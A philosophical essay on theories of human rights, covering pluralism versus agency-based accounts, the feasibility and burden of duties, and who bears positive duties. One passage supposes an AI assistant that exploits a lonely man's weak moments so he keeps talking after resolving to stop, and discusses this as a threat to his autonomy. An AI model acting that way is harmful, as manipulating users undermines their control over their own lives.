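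Griffin's general objection is that pluralism can't explain why our right to material and cultural resources stops at some minimum. Tasioulas replies that Griffin is just assuming that steps 2 and 3 don't work. Griffin also needs steps of this kind himself. An operation that would save someone's life at a ruinous cost protects her agency as much as anything could, so restricting human rights to agency doesn't by itself rule out a right to it.

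### Can the term have a settled meaning?

In his chapter in Ernst and Heilinger, Griffin worries that people have too few agreed criteria for telling when they are using the term "human right" correctly. The number of rights doesn't worry him, and he has no view about how many there are. Groups have strong reasons to claim the term for whatever they care about most, because someone who can demand a thing as her right no longer has to beg for it. Griffin thinks the pluralist makes this problem worse. He asks where the additional interests end, what "basic" means, and how much of an interest has to be at stake before it becomes a matter of human rights.

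He wants a definition that philosophers, lawyers, officials and activists could adopt, and that wouldn't become blurred over time. He calls these requirements uptake and durability. He admits that his restriction to normative agency is partly a stipulation, and that some of the alternatives, including a more pluralist one, explain human rights adequately. He objects to them on practical grounds, because he thinks even a few exceptions for infants would soon lead to others, until the term was as vague as before.

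Simpson (2021), in *Minimalism, Determinacy, and Human Rights*, makes a more careful case for modest standards. Simpson expects that two people listing the rights everyone needs for a minimally decent life would agree more closely than two people listing the rights needed for a somewhat better life. If so, people from different cultures should also find it easier to agree on new cases when the standard is lower. It would also be easier to work out what each right requires. Ireland's constitution requires the state to ensure "a certain minimum education", whereas the covenant of 1966 directs education to the full development of the human personality, which leaves a government much more to decide.

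Simpson's argument is about how much human rights should secure, while Tasioulas's pluralism is about which interests can ground them. A pluralist could count friendship and play at step 1 and still conclude, after considering the burden on others, that people have a right to very little of either. Simpson's argument therefore counts against pluralism only if the pluralist's threshold turns out to be generous.

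It is fair to ask what makes an interest "basic", since Tasioulas leaves his list open and gives no test for what else belongs on it. But the answer may not matter much. If an interest that everyone shares passes steps 2 and 3, it is hard to see why we should refuse the right because the interest isn't basic enough. The more serious problem is that he also gives no test for how much of an interest has to be at stake. He can say which considerations matter to a proposed right to internet access, for example, but people who accept his account may still disagree about whether the right exists. Griffin's followers would have to make a judgment too, about whether life without the internet falls short of normative agency, but they would have fewer considerations to argue about.

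Griffin's own definition might not pass his test of uptake. The United Nations adopted the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1989, and lawyers and campaigners would have to give up a large part of their work to accept a definition that denies babies human rights. It is also unclear whether people need to agree on the grounds of human rights to share the term. Griffin notes that the drafters of the Universal Declaration started from historical examples and avoided detailed justification because examples were easier to agree on. He could reply that this is why the term is now so vague.

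The dispute stems from a disagreement about what a theory of human rights is for. Griffin says that there is "no one truth to arrive at" about what human rights are, so he can reasonably choose the most useful definition. Tasioulas thinks there is a truth about which duties people's interests and dignity create, so an untidy answer may be inconvenient for treaty-makers without being wrong. Griffin's practical worry is still a reason for institutions to be careful about which rights they recognise, but it isn't a reason to think that a baby lacks a right.

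### Justifying rights across cultures

Miller has the opposite complaint, that pluralism follows existing human rights practice too closely. He thinks that practice includes many norms we can't justify to people of every culture. People in every society have basic needs, so a list based on needs should avoid imposing one society's values on others.

Tasioulas distinguishes two readings of this demand. On one, human rights must rest on interests that all human beings really have, and a pluralist can meet that requirement. A girl may be better off for learning to read even if her community sees no point in teaching girls. People can disagree about particular cases, such as whether everyone living in modern conditions has an interest in democratic participation, but these disagreements are about what is true of people and give no reason to exclude all interests except needs.

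Miller also requires the justification to connect with beliefs that people in each culture already hold. Tasioulas thinks this requirement would damage Miller's own list, because in some places many people support female genital mutilation and may not agree that a ban on it protects a basic need. He also doubts that acceptance has anything to do with the ultimate grounds of a right. Acceptance matters more when we decide which rights to write into international law and how to enforce them, since a treaty that nobody accepts will probably achieve little.

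This is a good reply to Miller, but wide disagreement still matters as evidence. If thoughtful people in many cultures deny that something is good for them, a pluralist should consider whether he has mistaken a local preference for a universal interest. According to Simpson, Sen suggests a test between Miller's and Tasioulas's. On Sen's view, we should ask what would survive open public discussion with a reasonably free flow of information, rather than which opinions the dominant voices in each society already share. A ban on genital mutilation has a much better chance of passing that test.

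### The conditions of a minimally good life

Some philosophers look for a position between a single interest and an open list. James Nickel argues in *Making Sense of Human Rights* (2007) that human rights secure the conditions of a minimally good life. He thinks these modest standards leave governments more discretion and are less likely to overwhelm their budgets. S. Matthew Liao argues in *The Right to Be Loved* (2015) that human rights protect the fundamental conditions for a good life, meaning an adequate range of the conditions people need to pursue the activities essential to a human life.

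In *Human Rights and the Minimally Good Life*, Hassoun tries to account for both needs and autonomy. A theory based only on autonomy leaves out people who lack it, and many theories based on interests neglect autonomy. She argues that people need whatever enables them to live a minimally good life, and that such a life characteristically includes autonomy. Autonomy requires some ability to reason about one's goals and make significant plans, enough freedom to carry out some of those plans, and good options to choose from. So if human rights protect the ability to live a minimally good life, they protect both needs and autonomy, and people who will never be autonomous can still have human rights.

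Tasioulas lists autonomy among the interests, so her complaint about interest theories doesn't apply to him. He objects that this family of views gets the explanation backwards, because we can't first work out what a minimally good life requires and then derive human rights from it. For example, a woman can have a recognisably good life in a country that bars women from high office, so a theorist who starts from the good life might miss that the country violates her rights. Tasioulas thinks we find out which conditions belong to the minimum by asking which ones people can demand from others as a matter of duty.

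Hassoun accepts part of this. She concedes that her account may not explain what is wrong with denying a vote to someone whose life remains minimally good, and she suggests that human rights could have further grounds, such as equality or dignity. With that addition, her view comes close to Tasioulas's. One difference is that she keeps a standard of life that is independent of anyone's duties. This has the advantage that we can say how badly off people are before we decide who should help them, but the standard doesn't determine what others owe them.

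### When a machine affects friendship or play

The accounts differ on cases where a machine changes someone's social life. Suppose a lonely man begins talking to an AI assistant every evening and over a year stops seeing his friends. For a pluralist, the loss of these friendships counts directly, even if he says he doesn't miss his friends. Whether he has gained a friend depends on whether the assistant cares how his life goes, not on whether he thinks of it as a friend. Even if he hasn't, he may have gained comfort or amusement, which also matter. None of this shows that anyone has violated his rights.

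Griffin would ask whether the man is still running his own life. If he drifted away from his friends freely and could go back to them, no human right is at stake, however much poorer his life has become. But if the software exploited his weak moments so that he kept talking after he had resolved to stop, it would threaten his autonomy, and the lost friendships would matter only as part of that threat.

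Miller would ask whether the man's life is still minimally decent. The needs listed above don't include friendship, but Miller doesn't claim the list is complete. Near-total isolation could plausibly put the man's life below the minimum, but losing two or three friends out of ten would not. Nickel and Hassoun would probably draw the line in a similar place, and Hassoun could also count any damage to the man's autonomy.

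The gap is wider if the man has advanced dementia and his care home replaces human visitors with a talking machine. Griffin can call this unkind and say that the home has failed in its obligations, but he can't say that it threatens a human right, because the man is no longer a normative agent. Under all the other accounts, we can at least ask whether it does. The pluralist can ask this most directly, since the man can still enjoy company and be hurt by its absence.

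Play is the interest that most makes the pluralist's list look too long. If cheating programs take the fun out of online chess, they set back an interest the pluralist recognises, though surely not one strong enough to give every player a human right to honest opponents. Griffin and Miller would exclude the case from the start. But if a warehouse uses scheduling software that leaves its workers no free time, all three can object. Miller can appeal to the need for leisure, and the pluralist to play and health. Griffin can argue that people who only work and sleep have little chance to pursue a life of their own, although his account gives no separate weight to the play they lose.

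## When is a duty feasible, and when does it cost too much?

Because Tasioulas lets any basic interest count at step 1, he needs steps 2 and 3 to stop human rights from covering everything that is good for people. Step 2 concerns only the people who would hold the right, and step 3 adds the burdens on others. Philosophers disagree most about these burdens. Some think a heavy enough burden means there is no duty, while others think the duty remains but people sometimes have good enough reason to break it.

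### Possible for everyone at once

Nobody can have a duty to do something impossible, so a right that would need such a duty doesn't exist. There is no right to be both alive and dead, which is logically impossible, or to give birth regardless of sex, which is biologically impossible. Tasioulas's further example is a right to travel between galaxies, which is impossible with present technology.

A duty is harder to judge when someone could fulfil it for any one person but not for everyone. If a country of one million people had an average income of $20,000 a year, providing one resident with a proposed right to $50,000 worth of luxury each year would take 5 cents from each inhabitant. Providing it for everyone would take two and a half times the country's entire income. Even if the country spent all its income on this right, it could provide the luxury for only 400,000 people and would leave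 the other 600,000 with nothing.

Critics of welfare rights, such as rights to food and medical care, argue that poor countries lack the resources to honour them. In reply, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron suggested that we should consider each person's claim on its own. He argued that any individual claim can be honoured, and that scarcity causes a problem only when we take all the claims together. Since each right belongs to an individual, he thought this problem didn't count against welfare rights. On this approach even the claim to luxury seems to pass, because the country can afford 5 cents a head.

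Tasioulas agrees with Waldron that the case for a right starts from each person's interests, not from the sum of everyone's. But a human right belongs to everyone, so it must be possible for everyone to have it at the same time. In *Justice and Feasibility*, Gilabert (2017) gives an example of something that is possible for each person but not for everyone at once. Any one worker can earn more than the national average, but no strike could win an above-average wage for every worker in the country.

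Tasioulas seems right about this, and his answer does little to weaken the rights Waldron wanted to defend. An adequate standard of living for everyone is very likely possible even where luxury for everyone is not. Citizens of a rich country may have a right to more than an adequate standard, but they would have it as citizens, not simply as human beings.

Joint possibility concerns general conditions, so a local shortage doesn't abolish a right. In *Human Rights*, an Oxford thesis, Capriati (2011) imagines that Sam and Luke will both die without a certain medicine, and Carl has enough for only one of them. She thinks both have a right to it. Carl can't satisfy both rights, but if he gave the medicine to neither man, it would be hard to deny that he had violated their rights. Tasioulas can accept this, since he allows that rights may conflict in particular circumstances. But if nobody could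 ever make enough for more than half the patients, he would have to deny that everyone has a right to the medicine itself. Perhaps everyone would still have a right to a fair chance of getting it, because everyone can have a fair chance.

### Goods that a duty would spoil

A duty can also fail at step 2 because it would be bad for the people it was meant to help. The clearest example is a duty to love someone romantically. Tasioulas thinks the problem goes beyond people's inability to control whom they love. He imagines a drug, like Puck's potion in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, that makes the person who takes it fall in love with someone chosen in advance. People could then carry out a duty to love, but their love would still not be freely given. It would also be inappropriate to blame people for failing to fall in love with you.

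This counts only against a duty to provide love. Other people can still have a duty not to stop you from marrying the person you love. Friendship is probably similar, since a person who visits you only because she owes you a visit is not quite acting as a friend. But many kinds of help are just as useful when people give them out of duty. If a nurse changes a dressing because it is her job, the wound heals just as well.

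Health is different because a duty to make people healthy could be fulfilled and still be objectionable. If the "highest attainable" standard of health in the 1966 United Nations covenant means one very high standard for everyone, nobody can deliver it, because people's genes differ. If it instead means the best health each person could have given their genes, officials would have to keep overriding people's decisions about what to eat, where to work and how to spend their free time. Tasioulas thinks people would lose too much autonomy. He suggests that the most we could defend at this stage is a right of access to health care, which people may, within limits, decline to use.

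Here we compare two interests of the same person, before we consider anyone else. A philosopher who counted only health could not make this comparison. The phrase "within limits" allows some compulsion, such as a seat belt law, but Tasioulas gives no rule for how much.

### What counts as too heavy a burden

Suppose the residents of the invented country now consider two rights to health care: a right to the best care available, which would cost $15,000 per person per year, and a right to decent care, which would cost $1,500. The table compares these with the right to luxury.

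| Proposed right | Yearly cost per person | Share of average income | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxury | $50,000 | 250% | Fails at step 2, because it is impossible for everyone |
| Best health care | $15,000 | 75% | Passes step 2 but very probably fails at step 3 |
| Decent health care | $1,500 | 7.5% | Passes both steps |

The best care is possible for everyone at once, and it would be good for the people who received it. But the country would have to devote three quarters of its work and materials to health, leaving $5,000 a head for food, housing, schools, courts and everything else. People would probably lose other things they have a right to. Decent care would leave $18,500 a head. Tasioulas reaches a similar conclusion without figures. He thinks a human right to the highest attainable standard of health care is unlikely to survive step 3, and that any duty to provide care will demand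 a good deal less.

Tasioulas gives some costs no weight when deciding whether a right exists. If white parents are outraged that black children attend their children's school, their distress is real, but it rests on the false belief that black people are inferior. If such distress counted, people could defeat a right against discrimination by being prejudiced enough. In *Saving Human Rights from Human Rights Law*, Tasioulas applies the same reasoning to prices. He says we shouldn't simply equate a burden with its market cost, because the existence of human rights would then depend on the moral flaws of the world as it is. For example, if a company charges $10,000 for a drug that costs $50 to make, the burden of supplying it may be much closer to $50.

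Prejudice can still affect what we should do. Tasioulas imagines people so hostile to openly gay teachers that they would bring down the whole education system to keep them out. In that case it may be best not to insist on the teachers' right for now. But the right still exists and has been infringed, so the people responsible owe the teachers an apology and reparation.

It can be hard to tell which costs rest on a moral mistake. Someone who believes that all taxation is theft will resent paying for other people's health care. If he is wrong, then under this rule his resentment doesn't count as a cost, but the money he pays does. We therefore have to settle some moral questions before we can apply the rule. That is easy enough for racism, where the mistake is clear, but harder where reasonable people disagree about what they owe each other.

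Tasioulas thinks that international lawyers often ignore burdens. The United Nations committee that interprets the covenant of 1966 has described a minimum core of health duties that states must meet at once. According to Tasioulas, commentators have pointed out that even the richest countries would find some of these duties difficult to meet. The economist William Easterly complained that the right to health is a claim on funds with "no natural limit", because anyone could become healthier with more care. Tasioulas replies that this is true of the interest in health but not of the right, which includes only what others have a duty to provide.

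This reply is fair, but it relies on step 3 for the limit, and step 3 doesn't give an exact one. Suppose that adding cancer drugs that prolong life by several months on average would cost $4,000 per person, a fifth of the invented country's income. The account doesn't settle whether everyone has a right to these drugs.

### Does cost cancel a duty or only excuse a breach?

Capriati agrees that a duty must be feasible. If nobody has discovered a cure for a man's illness, nobody wrongs him by failing to cure him. But she thinks that cost is different. She imagines that Rob tortures Carl with an electric charge. In one version, he does it to prevent five hundred people from suffering the same pain, in another to spare one person a worse shock, and in a third to avoid a shock himself. Some of these reasons are better than others, but she finds it hard to deny that Rob infringes Carl's right every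 time, even if he was permitted or required to do it. She concludes that cost can affect what a person ought to do all things considered, but that it doesn't determine whether he has a duty.

Tasioulas can agree with Capriati about Rob, because people can ordinarily refrain from torture at little cost. Capriati argues that refraining from an act can cost more than acting, and gives the case of a kidnapper who threatens to kill a father's child unless the father tortures another prisoner. But because such blackmail is rare, Tasioulas can say that the prisoner keeps the right not to be tortured even if the father can't bring himself to respect it.

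They disagree about costs that arise whenever anyone tries to fulfil the duty. If cost never cancels a duty, it seems that everyone in the invented country could have a right to the $15,000 of care. The government would then infringe a million people's rights every year, though with an excellent justification. If it also owed them compensation, it could afford neither the compensation nor the care.

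Tasioulas thinks infringements of rights should be unusual. He imagines that the police lock everyone inside a building for a day because they reasonably suspect that a terrorist hidden there is about to launch a massive attack. The police infringe the innocent people's right to liberty and owe them an apology, and perhaps compensation. The innocent people may also try to get out, as long as they don't endanger the operation. None of this is true of a murderer serving a just sentence, because the right to liberty already contains an exception for just punishment.

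Tasioulas thinks that courts make infringements of rights far too common when they rely on the doctrine of proportionality. Judges who apply it treat almost any legally recognised interest as a right, then ask whether the state had good enough reason to interfere with it. Mattias Kumm, a legal scholar who defends the doctrine, accepts that someone "does not have very much in virtue of having a right". Tasioulas takes this as a reason to reject the doctrine, because a right is supposed to give its holder a great deal.

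Capriati could reply that the limit applies earlier, when we work out which interests count. On her account, human rights protect equal opportunities for various goods. A benefit counts if it brings someone's opportunities closer to equality, or if it raises them without lowering other people's. If everyone in the invented country already had decent care, the most expensive care would not bring anyone closer to equality, so it would have to meet the second condition. She could argue that it doesn't, since paying for it would take money away from schools and housing. That may well be true, but then she has still taken the cost to other people into account.

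It seems best to treat the two kinds of burden differently, as with the rescue of a drowning child. An emergency may justify breaking the duty, while a burden that arises every time limits what the duty includes. Raz similarly writes that when opposing reasons prevail on some occasions and not others, the core right exists, although some of the more specific rights we might have derived from it don't.

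Capriati's position still has one practical advantage. Suppose an official tells a patient that she has no right to a treatment because it costs too much. If he is wrong about the cost, he has denied her both the treatment and the standing to complain. The people who would have to pay also have a motive to exaggerate the cost. On Capriati's view, the patient's complaint would stand until someone had justified the refusal to her.

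### Constraints that people can change

What a country can provide depends partly on how people run it. Gilabert therefore distinguishes hard constraints, such as logic and physical laws, which no one can change, from soft constraints, such as economic arrangements, political institutions and cultural attitudes, which can change over time. If a supposed duty conflicts with a hard constraint, there is no duty. If it conflicts with a soft one, the duty is less feasible, which may weaken it without cancelling it.

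Gilabert treats feasibility as a relation between an agent, an outcome and the circumstances. An outcome is feasible for someone if she is able to try to bring it about and would succeed if she tried. In one example, a spider is about to attack Pedro's helpless friend. Pedro would succeed if he tried to brush it away, but his phobia of spiders may make him unable to try. Gilabert hesitates to say that the rescue is feasible for Pedro, who might do better to call someone else.

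Soft constraints make feasibility a matter of degree. Gilabert imagines strikers choosing whether to demand a pay rise of 20% or 10%. Both are possible, but the smaller rise is very likely and the larger one very unlikely. Workers in severe poverty have good reason to settle for 10%, while fairly comfortable workers may reasonably take the risk of demanding 20%. Gilabert wants to avoid both pursuing outcomes that have almost no chance and accepting a bad situation as though nobody could change it. He therefore adds "dynamic duties" to expand our power to do later what we can't do now.

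Capriati applies the same distinction to human rights and goes further, arguing that soft constraints never cancel a duty to protect the interests behind human rights, but only affect what the duty involves. Suppose one region of a country has a single nurse for every 50,000 people, so the government can't give everyone there decent care this year. Capriati would say that it has a short-term duty to do what it can with the staff it has, and a long-term duty to train nurses and build clinics. The residents already have a right to care, even though it will take years to fulfil.

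This puts Capriati at odds with Nickel and Tasioulas, who give present conditions a larger role in limiting which rights exist. She quotes Nickel as saying that a human right must be "feasible to implement in an ample majority of countries today". She also quotes earlier work by Tasioulas, in which general facts about the political and economic institutions possible in the modern world help determine which human rights we recognise. Capriati objects that people need human rights to criticise such institutions, and cannot appeal to those rights against an unjust institution that helps determine what the rights are.

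The objection is stronger against Nickel than against Tasioulas. On Nickel's test, governments could apparently prevent a right from existing if enough of them ran their countries badly. Tasioulas counts only general and fairly entrenched facts, so one government's corrupt tax system doesn't count. He also discounts costs that rest on a denial of equal dignity. Slavery was entrenched for centuries, but he can say that slaveholders' losses never counted against the right not to be enslaved. He has more trouble with unjust arrangements that are widespread and don't depend on contempt for anyone, such as rules that let rich people hide their money abroad. If the resulting shortage of public money counts as an entrenched fact, it limits what poor people can claim.

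Capriati has the opposite difficulty, because almost all economic constraints are soft. With growth of 3% a year, the invented country would reach an average income of $50,000 in about 31 years. If a soft constraint only ever postpones a duty, the right to luxury would seem to become a duty to grow richer for three decades. Capriati would certainly reject this conclusion, and she can deny that human rights protect an interest in luxury. But then her account of which interests count, rather than feasibility, sets nearly all the limits on rights.

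A middle position is more plausible. Simpson points out that it is misleading to call a demand infeasible if people could bring about the conditions that would make it achievable. But he thinks we can still compare demands and prefer a framework that is easier to fulfil. On Gilabert's view, a low chance of success may also weaken a duty. So in the region with too few nurses, the government has a strong duty to start training more, because the method is well understood and likely to work. It would have a much weaker duty to pursue a scheme that had failed everywhere else.

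### What does "feasible" mean?

So far "feasible" has meant roughly "achievable", but philosophers disagree about exactly what it means. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, interpret the principle that "ought" implies "can" as the claim that a person ought to do something only if it is feasible for her. Which duties this rules out depends on what makes an act feasible.

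The political philosopher David Estlund proposes that an act is feasible for someone if she would tend to succeed were she to try and not give up. He makes an exception for rare pathological cases like Pedro's phobia. On his account, an act can be feasible even if the person is unlikely to do it. In his well-known example, you could easily dance like a chicken in front of your boss, though you almost certainly never will. If feasibility meant likelihood, selfish people would have no duty to do anything they were determined not to do. As Stemplowska (2016) describes this conditional account in *Feasibility*, feasibility also comes in degrees, since an act is more feasible the more likely it is to succeed if someone tries.

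A finance minister may say that decent health care for everyone is politically infeasible because voters would never accept the taxes. But if voters could pay and simply don't want to, their unwillingness doesn't show that they have no duty to pay. It does make the minister's task harder, and may give her good reason to begin with a smaller programme.

Even a test based on a tendency to succeed may excuse people from too much. Gilabert imagines a psychopath who threatens to kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack on your first try. With one chance in 52, you have no tendency to succeed. It would be odd to say that you have a duty to draw the jack, but you surely have a duty to pick a card. For this reason Gilabert opposes setting a fixed probability below which an outcome counts as infeasible. He adds that such a cut-off would hide differences between options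 on the same side of it. He developed the idea of degrees of feasibility partly with the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith, although they also kept a yes-or-no sense. Guillery argues against philosophers' attempts, including theirs, to define feasibility in yes-or-no terms.

Southwood (2022), in *Feasibility as Deliberation‐Worthiness*, holds that an action is feasible if it has the features that make it worth deliberating about when we decide what to do. Abolishing gravity, for example, lacks those features. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, accepts that we use judgments of feasibility to pick out what is worth deliberating about, but thinks we also use them to compare options that are all worth discussing, to predict what will happen, and to decide whom to blame.

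Southwood denies that the idea helps us decide whom to blame, because we often blame people for not doing what was infeasible for them at the time, for example when their own negligence made it infeasible. Carey replies that we blame such people because they could have acted differently earlier. His reply seems right, and it applies to the region without nurses. A government that failed to train any nurses for twenty years can't excuse itself by saying that it has none today.

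Carey's view also explains some of the confusion about human rights. Gilabert treats feasibility as descriptive and thinks we should weigh the value of an outcome separately. When Tasioulas says that a duty must be feasible, he includes whether its burdens are excessive, which is already a moral judgment. Part of his disagreement with Capriati is therefore about what "feasible" means. She calls the $15,000 of care feasible but says its cost may outweigh the duty to provide it, while he calls the duty infeasible because of its cost. Whether a duty remains after we have taken the cost into account is still a substantive question, because apology and compensation depend on the answer.

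Some philosophers doubt that feasibility should limit ideas of justice at all. Gheaus argues in *The feasibility constraint on the concept of justice* that a situation can be unjust even if nobody can put it right and nobody is responsible for it. She thinks calling such situations unjust gives people something to aspire to, especially since we are never certain how much we can achieve together. Southwood holds in *Feasibility and social justice* that feasibility limits only some kinds of claim about what justice requires.

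Tasioulas can accept that an injustice may have no wrongdoer, but not that a human right can be violated without one, because for him a right consists of duties that people can breach. A child dying of a disease that nobody can treat suffers a terrible loss, perhaps an unjust one, but nobody has violated her rights. Her death still gives people a strong reason, and perhaps a duty, to look for a cure.

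### Rights that change over time

If feasibility depends on circumstances, the list of human rights can change. Tasioulas gives the example of IVF. Nobody could have had a duty to provide it before doctors knew how to fertilise an egg outside the body, or could feasibly have found out. He thinks there may now be a human right to help with having children that includes IVF. The interest in having children hasn't changed, but other people can now do more about it. In his view, this explains why some additions to the list of human rights are legitimate and not just inflation.

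A fall in costs can have the same effect as an invention. If better equipment and cheaper drugs cut the cost of care from $15,000 to $1,500, the burden that defeated the right in the invented country would be gone, and its residents could claim care that their parents couldn't. AI assistants may have a similar effect on medical advice if they make reliable answers cheap enough.

Tasioulas also accepts that population growth or climate change may leave people less able to serve each other's interests, and that some existing human rights may then cease to apply to future generations. Suppose that people alive today use up so much water that in a century nobody can supply everyone with enough. On the four-step argument, the people living then would have no human right to an adequate supply. It would be strange if people could abolish their victims' claims by causing the shortage.

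Tasioulas can partly answer this from his own account. The duty to supply water in a century may lapse because nobody will be able to fulfil it, but people alive today can still avoid causing the shortage. Since future people will have the same interest in drinking water, that interest may already be strong enough to ground a duty not to make the supply impossible. Gilabert and Capriati could say something similar, because duties to extend what people can do later would make little sense if we were free to destroy it. And if Carey is right about blame, future people could blame those who caused the shortage, even though nobody alive then could have prevented it.

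## Does a human right bind every agent?

The invented country's government is the obvious party to train its nurses, but it is less clear who owes care to people whose government has collapsed. Tasioulas says it would be "pleasingly symmetrical" if a right that everyone holds also created duties for everyone, but he thinks nothing in his account implies this. His argument establishes that "others" have duties without specifying which others.

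Everyone has the negative duties, such as the duty not to torture or enslave anyone. Positive duties are more difficult. Lichtenberg (2010), in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the "New Harms"*, notes that people disagree about whether they exist and, if they do, how far they go. Onora O'Neill thinks that a hungry person has no human right to food until institutions give someone the task of providing it, because until then nobody in particular owes it to her. Henry Shue and Leif Wenar think that some agents do owe it to her. Capriati thinks that every moral agent does, except where constraints that the agent can't change prevent a specific act.

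### Shue's three duties

In *Basic Rights* (1980), Shue argued that a right brings three duties. Everyone must avoid depriving you of what the right protects, someone must protect you from people who try to, and someone must aid you if you lose it. For the right to food, this means that nobody may poison your crops, the police or the courts should stop a neighbour from doing so, and someone should feed you if the harvest fails.

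This undermines the old division between liberty rights, which supposedly require only restraint, and welfare rights, which require spending. The right not to be tortured requires police and courts as well as restraint, and the right to health requires someone to supply your medicine and forbids people to take it away. Human rights institutions similarly distinguish duties to "respect, protect, and fulfil".

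Phillips (2020), in *The Structure of Human Rights*, argues that each right matches exactly one duty. His argument concerns waiver, a right-holder's power to release someone from a duty. On the view he rejects, the right against torture matches duties not to torture, to aid victims, and to investigate and prosecute. Suppose a victim releases the police from investigating because she couldn't bear a trial. If she has waived her right against torture, it seems that anyone may torture her again. If she has kept it, we haven't explained why the police no longer owe her an investigation. Phillips concludes that she had three rights, one for each duty, and has waived one.

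Someone who thinks there is only one right could say that the right-holder has waived part of it. A lender who forgives the interest on a loan still has a claim to the principal. Phillips would presumably reply that the lender had two claims from the start. But Tasioulas has a reason to speak of one right, because all three duties secure the same thing, freedom from torture, and a person can give up one means of securing that freedom without giving up the freedom itself.

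That answer about waiver seems good enough. Phillips's view also has a drawback, which he discusses: it produces many more rights than the usual lists contain. But he is right that we need to keep the duties apart. If everyone must leave your crops alone but only some people must bring you a meal, there is no single answer to whether the right to food binds everyone. We can ask whom each duty binds without deciding how many rights there are.

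### Does a right need someone who owes it?

O'Neill's argument relies on a traditional distinction between perfect and imperfect duties. A perfect duty is fully specified. The duty not to torture, for example, forbids torturing anyone at any time. An imperfect duty leaves you some choice. If you have a duty to help the hungry, you can usually choose whom to help, how and when.

O'Neill holds that a right exists only if there are "identifiable others" with matching obligations, a condition called claimability. A hungry woman can tell any stranger that he must not rob her, but she can't tell any particular stranger that he owes her dinner. Institutions can change this, for instance if a law makes a ministry responsible for feeding people in her district. But then she has the right because she lives under that law, not simply because she is human.

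In *Beyond Claim-Rights*, Kahn (2020) explains why health care is a hard case for any view that treats human rights as claims on other individuals. Suppose a woman breaks her leg in a region with one nurse for 50,000 people. Who should treat her depends on who is nearby, who has the skills, and how great the burden would be for each of them. Sometimes it is best for whoever is there to act at once and for others to compensate that person later. Nobody could specify all this in advance. A government could assign the tasks, but on O'Neill's view people would then lack the right wherever no government had done so, and they are often the people who most need it.

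As Kahn notes, O'Neill thinks that some demands of social justice are important and global in scope without being human rights, so she doesn't conclude that we may ignore them. But on her view, several rights in the Universal Declaration aren't human rights, and a government that never sets up a health service doesn't violate anyone's right to one.

### Can a right exist before anyone assigns its duties?

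Waldron and Tasioulas think a right can exist before we know who bears the duty. On their view, if a woman's interest in having her broken leg set is weighty enough, and the duty is feasible, then others have a duty to her, and we still have to work out which others. People often reason this way. If a small child turns up alone at a railway station, she has a right to care before anyone has decided whether the staff, the police or a passer-by should look after her, and that right is the reason to decide.

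Capriati objects that this reply persuades only those who think that rights come before duties and explain them. Followers of Hohfeld hold that a right and its duty are the same relation described from two sides, so no right exists until someone has the duty. According to Capriati, Tasioulas concedes this.

The reply also seems to conflict with Tasioulas's claim that the content of a right is the content of its duties. But he can distinguish what the duties secure from who bears them, since he lets the allocation vary from country to country. He must have some idea of who would bear the duties, because step 3 weighs the burden on the bearers. He therefore has to show that a reasonable allocation is possible, but not that anyone has already made one. This condition is weaker than O'Neill's, and it fits the case of the child at the station.

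Ashford replies to O'Neill differently, arguing that many negative duties are unassigned too. In *The Inadequacy of our Traditional Conception of the Duties*, she points out that many serious harms now come from the combined behaviour of very many people, and that we can rarely say that any one of them seriously harmed a given victim. If a right needs an identifiable wrongdoer, then victims of such harms have no human rights claim, which few people who speak of human rights would accept. Ashford thinks that both positive and negative rights exist before institutions allocate the duties, and that these rights give us a reason of justice to reform the institutions.

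Capriati doubts that these duties are really unassigned. If many people together cause a harm, each of them has a clear duty to stop taking part. But what each person must do is not always so clear. Suppose 100 workshops each pour a litre of waste a day into a river that can safely absorb 20 litres a day. The people downstream surely have a right that the workshops not poison them. Yet the workshops could all cut their waste to a fifth of a litre, or 80 of them could stop while 20 carried on. Until someone chooses an arrangement, no workshop knows how much it must cut.

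Capriati could reply that every workshop should stop until they agree on a scheme. That is plausible, but it shows a difference that Ashford's argument doesn't remove. Someone with an unassigned negative duty can always be sure of meeting it by doing nothing, but being sure of meeting an unassigned duty to feed people would mean feeding everyone, which nobody can do.

Capriati's own answer to O'Neill is that claimability comes in degrees. If we knew nothing about who should receive help, what they should receive or when, it would be hard to see what purpose a right served. But a right doesn't need complete precision. In her example, Alex is ill and needs an injection of either of two medicines within 48 hours, and only Bob can give it. Alex has a right to treatment even though Bob may choose the medicine and the hour. Similarly, citizens have constitutional rights even though a constitution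 can't specify every measure the state must take.

The example shows that a duty can leave open what to do and when. But O'Neill's main complaint is about who bears the duty, and here we know it is Bob. If a hundred people could each give Alex the injection, we would still need to know whether all of them owe it or none in particular does. To answer this, Capriati needs her claim that everyone bears positive duties, so her reply to O'Neill is only as strong as her arguments for that claim.

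Kahn suggests that calling something a human right means that the interest is important enough for governments to give it priority, and that all moral agents have weighty duties to make considerable efforts towards a social order that guarantees it to everyone. She would give up the idea that human rights consist of claims on particular agents. Her view fits Article 28 of the Universal Declaration, which says that everyone is entitled to a social and international order in which people can fully realise their rights. It also lets her include rights that nobody can yet secure without creating new institutions.

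Her account loses something that Tasioulas wants to keep. If the woman with the broken leg has no claim on anyone, it is hard to explain why she in particular may resent a failure to help her. But we can accept Kahn's duty to build institutions without giving up claims. We could say that people owe it to the woman to help create a system in which someone has the job of treating her.

### Giving the duties to some agents

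In his 1988 article "Mediating Duties", Shue argued that we can't each have duties to help everyone. If there were 200 million hungry children, giving each of them a penny would cost $2 million, far more than most people have. By contrast, he could "easily leave alone" billions of people. He therefore proposed a division of moral labour in which every right-holder has someone to help them, but nobody has to help more than a small minority of the world's people.

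He suggested two principles for dividing the work: people have their strongest duties to those closest to them, and well-off people have duties to the needy who share their institutions. Capriati replies that these principles leave some people out. Someone whose family has died has no close relations, and someone in a society without a government shares no institutions with anybody. If we drop the principles and divide the work so that nobody is left out, we have to ask whose work it is.

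She illustrates the point with two parents, Hans and Katie, whose sons both need lifts to music and sports lessons. Each parent might drive one boy, or one might drive both boys to music and the other drive both to sport. Either arrangement makes sense only because both parents already had a duty to both boys. Capriati thinks a division of labour among strangers likewise presupposes that they all already had a duty.

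The analogy is helpful, but parents have duties to their children that strangers may not have. Shue could say that our only duty to distant strangers is to help set up a fair division. But that is still a positive duty, and he gives no reason to think that only some people have it. Capriati seems right that Shue's proposal is mainly about how to carry out our duties, and is compatible with everyone having them.

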